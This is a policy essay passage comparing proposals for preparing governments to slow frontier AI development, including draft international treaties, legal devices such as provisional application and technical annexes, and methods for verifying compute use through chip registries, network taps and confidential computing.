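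The argument depends mostly on the fourth assumption. Winter and Bullock support it by pointing to the time needed to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers, but they don't measure how long any of these takes. Governments can improvise. In summer 2026, the Trump administration restricted several frontier models at short notice, though with few rules and little transparency (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). At the national level, then, preparation may improve the quality of a decision more than its speed.

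Their argument also depends on governments recognising the danger while there is still time to use what they have built, an assumption missing from the list. Winter and Bullock suggest that a strong response may become politically inevitable once dire risks start to appear, but even if it does, it could come too late.

The word "radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. In their view, even a 5% chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history would justify a measure. This is a good argument for a large budget, but it does little to help governments choose between measures, because advocates of nearly every AI policy proposal could claim a 5% chance of helping. Experts and political capital are also limited in a way that money is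 not, so using them for one measure takes them from another.

For the problem of short timelines, the bigger gap in Winter and Bullock's advice is international. They favour sharing information with allies but oppose a treaty banning frontier AI, which they think has no realistic chance in the near future. A country that followed all their advice would have a capable domestic regulator but no way to check what a rival was building.

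Two months later, on 8 June, OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) published *Built for broad benefit*, a plan that called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of its goals would be to make coordinated action possible, including slowing frontier development "when needed". They did not specify who would decide when a slowdown was needed, or how the organisation would make anyone comply. In May OpenAI had backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). When Altman promoted an international forum in July, SiliconANGLE (2026) called enforcement the open question.

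The best-supported version of this idea is also the shortest, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatures in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported 1,224 a day after publication. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

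In an early count, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. They also understate support at the top of the companies, where the organisers seem to have focused their efforts.

As thezvi points out, people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or when to intervene. One OpenAI signatory, Leo Gao, wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Another said he was not in favour of stopping. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. He believed the United States and China would be enough to begin with. This range of views gives the request political weight, but the signatories have only postponed their disagreement about when to use the tools.

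| Proposal | Who could activate it | What activation would do | Duties before activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, September 2024 | National authorities, coordinated by an international body | Start agreed responses to an AI emergency | Registration, incident reports, safety cases |
| Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | States acting together | Halt dangerous AI worldwide, perhaps for decades | Monitoring, but no halt |
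| Winter and Bullock, April 2026 | National governments | Bring in whatever regulation proves necessary | Reporting, transparency, audits |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Not specified | Slow frontier development | None specified |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Not specified | Slow frontier development | None |

### What governments can make ready

The preparations in these proposals consist of law, technology, organisation and decision procedure. If work on all four can proceed at the same time, the slowest determines how long governments wait after they decide:

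B₂ = max(law, technology, organisation, procedure),

where each term is the time that part still needs. Suppose the law still needs three years, the technology two and the organisation one. Training every inspector in advance would then save no time at all, because the regime would still have to wait three years for its legal basis. Governments will be tempted to prepare whatever is easiest, and this can leave B₂ unchanged.

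Legal preparation includes draft treaties as well as national laws that let a government inspect a data centre or stop a training run. Companies may need an exemption from competition law before they can agree with each other to slow down. Diplomats and officials can draft all of this early, but they cannot secure the consent of parliaments and rival governments in advance. Even domestic legislation can be hard to pass. Winter and Bullock note that the US Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023.

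Legal texts also go out of date while they are held in reserve. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model at the time, and had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. Winter and Bullock would leave such definitions to a regulator, who can revise them faster than a legislature can. That makes the option easier to maintain but gives officials more discretion.

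The technology consists mainly of ways to verify what developers are doing. IDAIS participants had in mind independent audits, software that records training, and mechanisms built into AI chips, all designed to protect confidential information. They wanted funding for safety and verification research to reach a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. Scientists can start this work without a treaty, but data centre owners may refuse to install the resulting tools until they have to.

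An organisation needs staff, secure laboratories and channels for sharing secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent because its preparatory commission trained inspectors before the treaty entered into force, but that commission already had a signed treaty to prepare for. An AI inspectorate set up in advance might have to retain experts for years with no treaty in sight, while companies offer them far more money. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector specialists whom the US government could call on for advice in an emergency. This would reduce the cost of retaining experts, although many of the reservists would presumably work for the companies they were advising on.

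The decision procedure sets out who can activate the regime, on what evidence, and how the measures end. It can be written down quickly, but agreeing on it could take much longer because it settles who can stop a rival's most valuable project. Without it, governments could have a signed text, working monitors and trained inspectors, and still spend the warning time arguing about whether to use them.

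Judging by earlier treaties, law takes the longest to put in place, and drafting takes up only part of that time. Among the tasks that can begin without anyone's consent, developing verification technology probably takes longest, because scientists still have to invent parts of it and any new chips would have to replace those already in use. This ranking is a judgement, because nobody has yet built a verification system for AI and measured how long it took.

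### Can preparation become an excuse?

A government that funds a research programme can tell its critics that it is dealing with the problem. This worry predates all of these proposals. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* observed that people were already planning how to coordinate a future slowdown, while hardly anyone was considering actively slowing AI now. Nate Soares of MIRI had a related complaint about "Pacing the Frontier", which he welcomed as progress but thought played down the danger and should have mentioned an option to stop.

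Supporters reply that preparing and acting are separate decisions, and that people can support both. Winter and Bullock tell people who want stricter rules to back the measures the two propose while still campaigning for stricter ones. Some politicians have also asked for both. The signatories of a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) called on frontier laboratories to set up a pacing framework immediately, with independent verification. They did not see the framework as a replacement for government action, which they expected to move more slowly than the technology.

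How much the objection matters depends on what governments would do otherwise. If none of them would restrict AI today, preparing for later does not displace any restrictions. That was Barnett and Scher's reading in May 2025. That reading had become a little less certain by autumn 2026, when a US senator was calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence. One precaution is to include some duties that start immediately, as IDAIS did with model registration, so that governments and companies have something to comply with before the emergency.

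### Whose interests does it serve?

A company that wants no rules this year can safely support rules for a later year. OpenAI called for a body that could slow AI down in the same document that made an automated AI researcher one of its three main goals. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* found the combination somewhat awkward. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reported that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors were unlikely to welcome an immediate slowdown.

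Altman and Pachocki expected that by March 2028, less than two years after they wrote, AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. If that speeds up progress, the company is shortening the warning time that its proposed organisation would need.

The companies' defence is that none of them can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a view shared by American AI developers, and experts told Nolan that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals. They said the laboratories wanted a neutral party, backed by governments, to check that everyone was slowing down together. This is plausible, and tools for pacing would be just as useful even if the people who asked for them had selfish motives.

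A fairer way to judge the companies is by what they accept now. According to Winter and Bullock, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic objected in principle to a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, and some leading developers have asked for compulsory audits. But Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would only have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Letting outside inspectors measure how much computation goes into training would be much stronger evidence of good faith, and companies could allow this before any slowdown began.

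### Who will pay for it?

Preparation costs money every year and may never visibly achieve anything, so it is an easy target for cuts. The American record is discouraging, even though hardly anyone publicly opposes testing AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much funding as its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Winter and Bullock, a Senate bill for a federal evaluation programme never had a serious chance of passing. The US government also abandoned the Biden-era reporting rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

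One answer is to choose capacities that are useful in the meantime. An institute that tests models for cyber risks has work every week, which keeps its staff in practice, whereas an inspectorate with nothing to inspect has to be justified by the possibility of an emergency. Company support may also help. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making the American centre the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. "Pacing the Frontier" did not mention a sum or a deadline, so it was easier to sign but will also be easier to neglect.

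Announcing an emergency plan without funding it could be worse than doing nothing if it misleads governments. They might put off other measures because they wrongly believe they could activate the plan when needed.

### Powers that someone could misuse

An inspectorate that can find and stop any large training run could also help a government shut down a competitor or a critic. Barnett and Scher accept that someone might abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends. In their comparison of strategies, they rate a halt as having a low risk of war, misuse or loss of control, but a medium risk of locking in a bad political order. They hope that careful design and enforcement by many countries would contain that risk.

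Winter and Bullock, by contrast, leave out the most dangerous powers. They considered recommending wider emergency authority for the US government but decided against it, partly because of the government's dispute with Anthropic. In their view, officials appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need to take similar action against a company in a real emergency. The measures they do recommend, such as testing models and hiring experts, give officials more knowledge without much more power over citizens. Elected politicians would oversee the agencies to guard against regulators looking for reasons to use their new tools.

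That reply works well for a national testing institute, but it doesn't help with an international halt, where governments would be preparing the power to stop a project. The main safeguard there is to require several governments to agree before anyone can use that power, which also makes it harder to use in a real emergency. Suppose three governments decide independently, and each would vote to activate the regime in 80% of real emergencies and 10% of attempts at abuse. Requiring all three to agree, instead of letting one decide alone, would reduce successful abuse from 10% of attempts to 0.1%, but the regime would also stay switched off in nearly half of real emergencies, up from 20%.

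## Can a treaty be drafted before states are ready to sign it?

Researchers have already drafted several AI treaties that no government asked for. These drafts help with short timelines only if they shorten the later negotiation. Whether they do depends on who wrote them, which issues they settle and how long they stay usable.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The fullest example is the draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with notes that explain the wording and cite older treaties with similar provisions.

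The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, requires monitoring from 10^22 FLOP and sets a limit of 16 H100 chips outside declared sites. It also caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it might limit how much people improve them.

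The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, and would be its only members at first. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body would do the daily work. A training run between the two limits could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre had approved it in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list.

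Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly. Other countries could recommend amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed on it. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during those months it would have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. India or France would therefore have no vote on what Washington and Beijing later agreed, and could leave only by losing the use of this hardware. The drafters expect most countries to join anyway once they understand the danger, and the council could admit more members.

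A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets the same computing limits but takes the opposite approach to who should decide. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its council has 15 members, ten of them elected, and makes most decisions by majority, so the United States could lose a vote about its own companies. People who agree on the danger and the computing limits have therefore still produced very different answers to the question governments would care about most, which is who decides.

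If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the parties to MIRI's agreement could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. They would promise in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. That promise could not bind a country that had never joined, so a strike on an outsider could still start a war.

The text is not ready to sign. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and leave many details to unwritten annexes. None of the fifteen articles is devoted to signature, ratification or entry into force, which took more than four years for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The timetable is also inconsistent, because countries would have 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared sites, but in an appendix on finding chips, Scher and colleagues expect registration of the smallest clusters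 to run into the second year.

Another appendix, Appendix C, describes how governments might reach the full agreement in six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, confidentially tell each other each year about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs.
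3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time gained to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. Governments put those solutions into practice and allow superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues give no dates for the stages, which they present as one possible path, not a recommendation. The plan has no binding limits until its fourth stage, so the objection from short timelines applies to it too. The website text advises against smaller steps for roughly that reason.

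### Drafts that settle less

Other drafters have left more for states to decide later. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling two years earlier, banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and regulating those from 10^21. Countries would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, and they must write and regularly test emergency plans for halting a dangerous training run. But they would only promise to negotiate in good faith about an agency to verify compliance. States could probably sign this text sooner than MIRI's, but they would still have to negotiate about inspectors afterward, which would be hard.

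*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Once a model's training passed a computing threshold, auditors would examine the model and its developer's security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

A government could sign this treaty without believing that AI development has to stop, because a pause would depend on what the auditors found. The audit is the weak point. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make tests of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive, and Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

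At the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, offer an outline instead of a full text. States would first sign a convention with shared aims and a regular conference, then negotiate protocols on particular subjects. An early protocol on safety would sort AI systems into four tiers:

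- Systems with negligible risk need no international rules.
- Systems with manageable risk need a licence that meets common standards.
- Only a joint international laboratory may build and run systems in the next tier, whose risk is just tolerable.
- Nobody may build systems with unacceptable risk until better safety measures exist.

| Draft | What brings a model under the rules | Strongest measure | Who decides | Main work left for later |
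|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^21 FLOP | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | All parties, at a yearly conference | The verification agency |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024 | Level of risk | Ban until safety improves | A conference, later a council | Most of the obligations |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | A computing threshold | Pause after a bad audit | A network of safety institutes | Reliable tests |
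| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^22 FLOP | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, with force as a last resort | The United States and China | Technical annexes and terms of ratification |

### What makes a text usable in a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House set three requirements for an "off-the-shelf" treaty text:

- States have already settled the core of the text, including the main obligations, the wording, how to carry it out and, in general terms, how to deal with breaches.
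- The rest is modular, so that negotiators can pick the parts that fit the crisis and amend them afterwards.
- Governments can use enforcement mechanisms that already exist, alone or alongside new ones.

None of the four drafts meets the requirement for a settled core, because no state has agreed to any of them. MIRI's text is detailed, but only its drafters have agreed on its terms.

MIRI's draft is also harder to divide into separate agreements than CIGI's protocols. Scher and colleagues expect states to spread its contents over several agreements, but the parts depend on one another. A ban on large training runs achieves little if nobody knows where the chips are, and the ban becomes less effective every year unless states also restrict research on algorithms.

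The Conditional AI Safety Treaty comes closest to using existing enforcement, since national institutes already test models, though they would need new powers to stop a company. AI has no international body like the IAEA, which had existed for eleven years when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. The diplomats who wrote that treaty had a large advantage because they could hand inspections to an existing agency.

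Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that states could start drafting now and leave the hard questions about enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until they approve the text. This would make it easier to begin, but would push the hardest bargaining into the crisis, when there is least time for it. States similarly postponed an annex to the Pandemic Agreement, and that has kept the treaty closed for signature since May 2025.

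International organisations can also prepare procedures that need no treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to a market shock caused by AI. But an organisation can only do this within its existing mandate, and none has a mandate to stop a training run.

### Legal devices that save time

One way treaty lawyers can get rules working sooner is to use a framework convention with protocols, which lets states agree on the easier subjects without waiting for the harder ones. In November 2000 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against organised crime together with protocols on human trafficking and migrant smuggling. A protocol on illegal firearms took about six months longer, but the dispute over it did not hold up the rest.

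A framework convention can also obscure how long binding rules take to arrive. States signed the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992, but their first binding targets for cutting emissions took effect only in 2005. A framework convention on AI would do little about superintelligence until its safety protocol was in force, so if timelines are short, the date the protocol takes effect matters more than the date the convention is signed. Cass-Beggs and colleagues make that protocol an early priority.

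Provisional application lets states follow a treaty before it formally binds them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes. The convention was due to bind Syria from 14 October, but the Syrian government agreed to apply the rules at once, and inspectors arrived on 1 October. That saved only two weeks, but the saving could be much larger for a new treaty that takes years to ratify. However, some constitutions do not let a government apply a treaty that parliament has not approved, and a state can usually end provisional application by announcing that it will not join.

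Drafters can also put lists and numbers in technical annexes, which states can change without amending the whole treaty. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model. Under its simplified procedure, a technical change recommended by the executive council is approved unless a member objects within 90 days. The change takes effect 180 days after members are notified of the approval.

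The procedure is slower when a member objects. In October 2018, after the Novichok poisoning in the English city of Salisbury, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding nerve agents of that type to the convention's lists. Russia objected, so the decision went to a conference of all members. The change took effect 20 months after the proposal, in June 2020. If the efficiency of AI algorithms tripled each year, they would become about six times as efficient in that time (3^(20/12) ≈ 6.2).

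Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a computing limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so either the United States or China could still undo it.

Review and exit clauses also save time, because they let governments sign without first agreeing on how long the restrictions should last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

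*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on arms and the environment and finds none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. For AI, it recommends limits for a fixed period, followed by conditions for relaxing them. A new organisation, set up when the agreement begins, would write those conditions. Governments could therefore sign before anyone knows what would count as proof that AI is safe. But the fixed period would give companies an expiry date to prepare for and a single moment to lobby against renewal.

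Finke would let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre has taken to build. If a country outside the agreement began building one to catch up, the members could leave in time to stay ahead. MIRI would require 12 months' notice and make a leaving country give up its chips, to prevent members from quitting in order to race. Finke's clause would be easier for governments to accept, but would give the remaining members much less warning.

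### Do ready drafts speed up agreement?

Wilkinson and colleagues' main example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down HFCs, a group of chemicals that warm the climate. They write that a complete US-led draft was ready years before the politics changed, and that states could then act on it fairly quickly.

The dates support this only if the count starts late:

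| Event | Date | Time until adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Micronesia and Mauritius propose an amendment | Spring 2009 | About 7.5 years |
| The United States, Canada and Mexico make a joint proposal | Later in 2009 | About 7 years |
| Presidents Obama and Xi agree to work together on HFCs | June 2013 | 3.3 years |
| The parties agree in Dubai to work towards an amendment in 2016 | November 2015 | 11 months |
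| The parties adopt the amendment in Kigali | October 2016 | None |
| The amendment enters into force | January 2019 | 2.2 years afterwards |

Drafts existed for almost the whole period, so the lack of a text cannot explain most of the delay. Even after the American and Chinese leaders reached an understanding, adoption took more than three years. Governments took about six and a half years to decide (A) and a little over three more to bring the amendment into force (B).

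The final amendment also differed from the North American proposal, which had one timetable for developing countries. The amendment has two, because India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states negotiated a later start. Negotiators still had to settle who would act when and who would pay.

The drafts may well have shortened those last 11 months, since governments had spent years studying them. But the Montreal Protocol also had yearly meetings, a fund for developing countries and an established procedure for amendments. An AI treaty would start with none of these, so the Kigali Amendment is weak evidence that a draft alone can shorten negotiations.

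The two nuclear accident conventions of 1986 are a better case. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the IAEA developed two sets of voluntary guidelines. The first, published in 1984, covered helping a country after a nuclear accident, and the second, published in 1985, covered reporting accidents that might affect other countries. After Chernobyl, government experts met in Vienna on 21 July 1986 and finished the texts of both conventions by 15 August.

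The experts drew heavily on the guidelines. The convention on assistance deals with many of the same issues as the 1984 document, including who directs foreign teams, who pays for them and what legal protection they have. The experts' main addition was to make the arrangements binding.

The experts mostly avoided political questions that the guidelines could not settle. States must report a release that could matter for another country's radiological safety, but the convention sets no level at which that duty begins. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. These light obligations also help explain why the drafting went quickly. Still, four weeks is very short for two treaties, and the experts probably could not have finished in that time without existing text to work from.

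In both cases governments, or an organisation they ran, had prepared the text. Outsiders wrote all four of the AI drafts, and those who wrote the website text say they are not policymakers and do not know international law well. The closest precedent for their work is the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which lawyers, scientists and campaigners wrote in 1997 and Costa Rica circulated at the UN that year. Twenty years later, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons after less than four months of formal talks. But diplomats wrote their own, much shorter text, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

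When states negotiate a text, their diplomats put square brackets around wording they dispute, so anyone who picks up the draft later can see what remains to be settled. Outsiders cannot supply that information. MIRI's draft has brackets too, but they mark details for later annexes, so readers can't tell from them which clauses China would refuse.

A government could change the status of an outsider's draft by submitting it as its own proposal, even if it expected no quick agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest using the UN's Global Dialogue for informal talks, in which officials could discuss a text without committing their governments. Similar talks took place alongside the formal HFC negotiations. Such talks would reveal which parts of a draft need work, though they would not produce consent.

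### How a draft goes out of date

The FLOP thresholds in a draft treaty can quickly become outdated. Miotti's 2023 ceiling and MIRI's 2025 ceiling are both 10^24 FLOP. But at the usual rate of algorithmic progress, a training run of that size in 2025 could produce a model that would have taken about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, so the same ceiling allowed more capable models.

A compute limit would keep becoming less strict while states negotiate. The five older regimes took a median of 3.6 years to go from formal talks to entry into force. As a rough correction, drafters would have to divide the limit by about 52 (3^3.6) to keep it equally strict over that period. MIRI's ceiling would fall from 10^24 to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the level at which monitoring now begins.

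Waiting also makes a low limit harder to accept. In 2025 MIRI's ceiling was already below the computation used to train openly available models such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and every new model above the ceiling gives another company or country a reason to object. States have accepted limits below what they already had, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. For AI, though, governments have so far preferred much higher thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and that President Biden's order set one at 10^26. Both used these thresholds to impose duties on developers, not to ban training.

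Regular reviews help a treaty keep up with algorithms, which become three times as efficient in a year at the usual rate. Some researchers want reviews every couple of months, which would cut the improvement between reviews to about 20%. A treaty could also lower the limit automatically each year unless its members voted otherwise, so that a deadlock would no longer loosen the rules.

Neither method works well when there is a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, and a limit on training does not count that extra computation.

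A draft can have flawed definitions as well as flawed numbers. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a company could argue that the treaty does not count most of its training. MIRI's draft either converts operations to a 16-bit standard or counts them unconverted, whichever gives the higher total.

General wording often lasts longer than technical thresholds. Under MIRI's draft, chips in different places count as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits a second. Google's four-region training experiment used much slower links, but it would still fall under the rules because the draft also covers any chips that someone has networked to work on a task together. CIGI's tiers go further and use no technical numbers, so somebody has to decide how risky a system is, and nobody can yet measure that well.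 By contrast, regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a nuclear plant to stay below one in 10,000 a year, and engineers have methods for estimating it.

The institutions that a draft treaty relies on can also change before states sign it. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on a network of AI safety institutes, but Britain has since renamed its institute to stress security, the American one is now a centre for standards and innovation, and the network has dropped "safety" from its name. A government that wanted to use the text today would first have to check whether these bodies were still willing to take on the role it gives them.

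Rules about voting, amendments and withdrawal go out of date much more slowly than any of this, so work done on them now would stay useful. But they are also the rules that outsiders are least able to settle, so governments need to help draft them.

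## Can verification be made ready before there is an agreement?

Much of the preparation for verification can be done before there is an agreement. Engineers can build and test monitoring equipment, and governments can start recording where new chips go. But inspectors cannot enter a rival's data centres, or install anything in them, without that rival's consent, so some of the preparation always has to wait for the agreement.

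*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A state has to show that the AI work it declares is what it claims to be, and other states have to be confident that it has declared everything. Under an agreement to limit training, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, whether they are training new models or running finished ones, and what kind of model a developer is training. Governments could soon use a crude method to check each of these, but engineers still have to develop the better methods.

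### Where are the chips?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a crude method of verification in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper explains that this could begin almost immediately with existing technology, but only in countries that let the inspectors in.

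Supply-chain records can help before there is an agreement. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. With so few manufacturers to watch, governments could follow each new chip from production to its data centre. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global registry of chips, a record of everyone who has held each one, and identity checks on buyers.

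Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how much public information reveals about them. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and the sites Epoch had located held only 15% of the total.

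That 15% is a low estimate of what governments could find, because Epoch looked only for large sites and had no spies or legal powers. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail. As dangerous models need less computation, inspectors have to look for smaller sites, which are more numerous and look more like ordinary buildings.

A registry would limit this problem, because searchers would only have to find the chips made before tracking began. Starting the registry late would leave more chips to find, and no planned technology would make up for that.

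The method that needs development is to have chips report their own location. A chip would answer messages from servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within t seconds is at most

d = c × t / 2

from the server, where c is the speed of light. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. That is precise enough to show that a chip is in the wrong country, and the owner does not have to admit anyone or reveal the exact site. But each chip has to prove its identity with a secret digital key, and the security of current chips would not reliably protect that key from a well-resourced government.

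### Are they training a model?

Most chips that can run a finished model can also train a new one, so counting chips does not show whether their owner is training models or only running them. The simplest evidence comes from declarations and records. Cloud companies already log chip-hours, power use and network traffic to bill their customers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software trained on such data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

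That result comes from settings where the operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who is trying to mislead it, and Ansari found no published rate of false alarms for detection from power use. Each false alarm could set off a dispute between governments. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of honest jobs, a site that ran 1,000 honest jobs a day would have 50 false alarms daily.

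Inspectors could also restrict what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart find it especially promising to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger flows of data needed for many groups to train one model together. Engineers could probably set this up with small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the site, but they would not need to see the owner's code.

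Dedicated monitoring hardware would give more detail. A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting the flow. The research blogger nacicankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap for verification would keep only timestamped digital fingerprints of the data. The owner would keep the data, and inspectors could later ask for samples and check them against the fingerprints.

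The parts for such taps already exist, and stock exchanges use similar devices. nacicankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's price, and taps on its internal connections about 0.2–1.5%. For a $10 billion centre, that is under $1 million for the outside connections and $20–150 million for the internal ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the outside connection, which all traffic between the owner and the chips has to pass through.

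On-chip mechanisms would go further by counting a chip's operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that could do this, but they were built for finding faults, and their counts would be weak evidence if a chip's owner wanted to falsify them. FlexHEG, a stronger design, adds a small guard processor to each AI chip and seals it in a tamper-resistant enclosure.

Whichever method they use, inspectors then have to do the accounts. They add up all the computation a site could have done, subtract what they have verified, and check that the remainder is too small for a prohibited run. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, each working at half its nominal speed. In a year it performs about

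10,000 × (5 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

To rule out a single run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.4% of that total. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would require about 94%. A stricter limit therefore requires much better monitoring, and lowering the limit to offset better algorithms makes the inspectors' job harder.

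### What are they training?

An agreement may allow some training and prohibit the rest, depending on the method or on what the finished model can do. To check compliance, auditors could quickly start reading the developer's code and records and interviewing its staff. Whistleblower programmes could start just as quickly. Both depend on people telling the truth, and a full audit exposes the secrets that companies and armies most want to protect.

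*Confidential computing*, a security feature of recent AI chips, partly avoids that exposure. Two parties agree on a program, run it on data that neither shows the other, and see only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks this method could be used widely today for commercial models. He would not trust it with state secrets, because confidential computing was not designed to withstand an attack by the United States or China.

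For secrets of that kind, researchers propose a neutral data centre that the rival states build and guard together. It would work roughly like this:

1. While a model trains, monitoring hardware in the developer's own data centre produces *cryptographic commitments*. These are short strings that fix what the data was without revealing it.
2. The developer later sends the data to the neutral centre.
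3. Computers there check that the data matches the commitments, so the developer cannot substitute a harmless version.
4. They rerun some of the training or test the model, then release only the verdict.

The neutral centre doesn't have to repeat all the work. If inspectors rerun a random fraction f of all training segments, and a prohibited run contains n of them, the chance of checking at least one is

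1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of records are false, rerunning 300 chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one false record. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record, which researchers are still working to achieve.

Even a perfect check of what a developer trained would not show that the model was safe. Baker and colleagues treat whether a model is safe as a separate problem, since inspectors can only confirm that a developer followed the technical rules, and the rules may be the wrong ones.

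### How long would it take?

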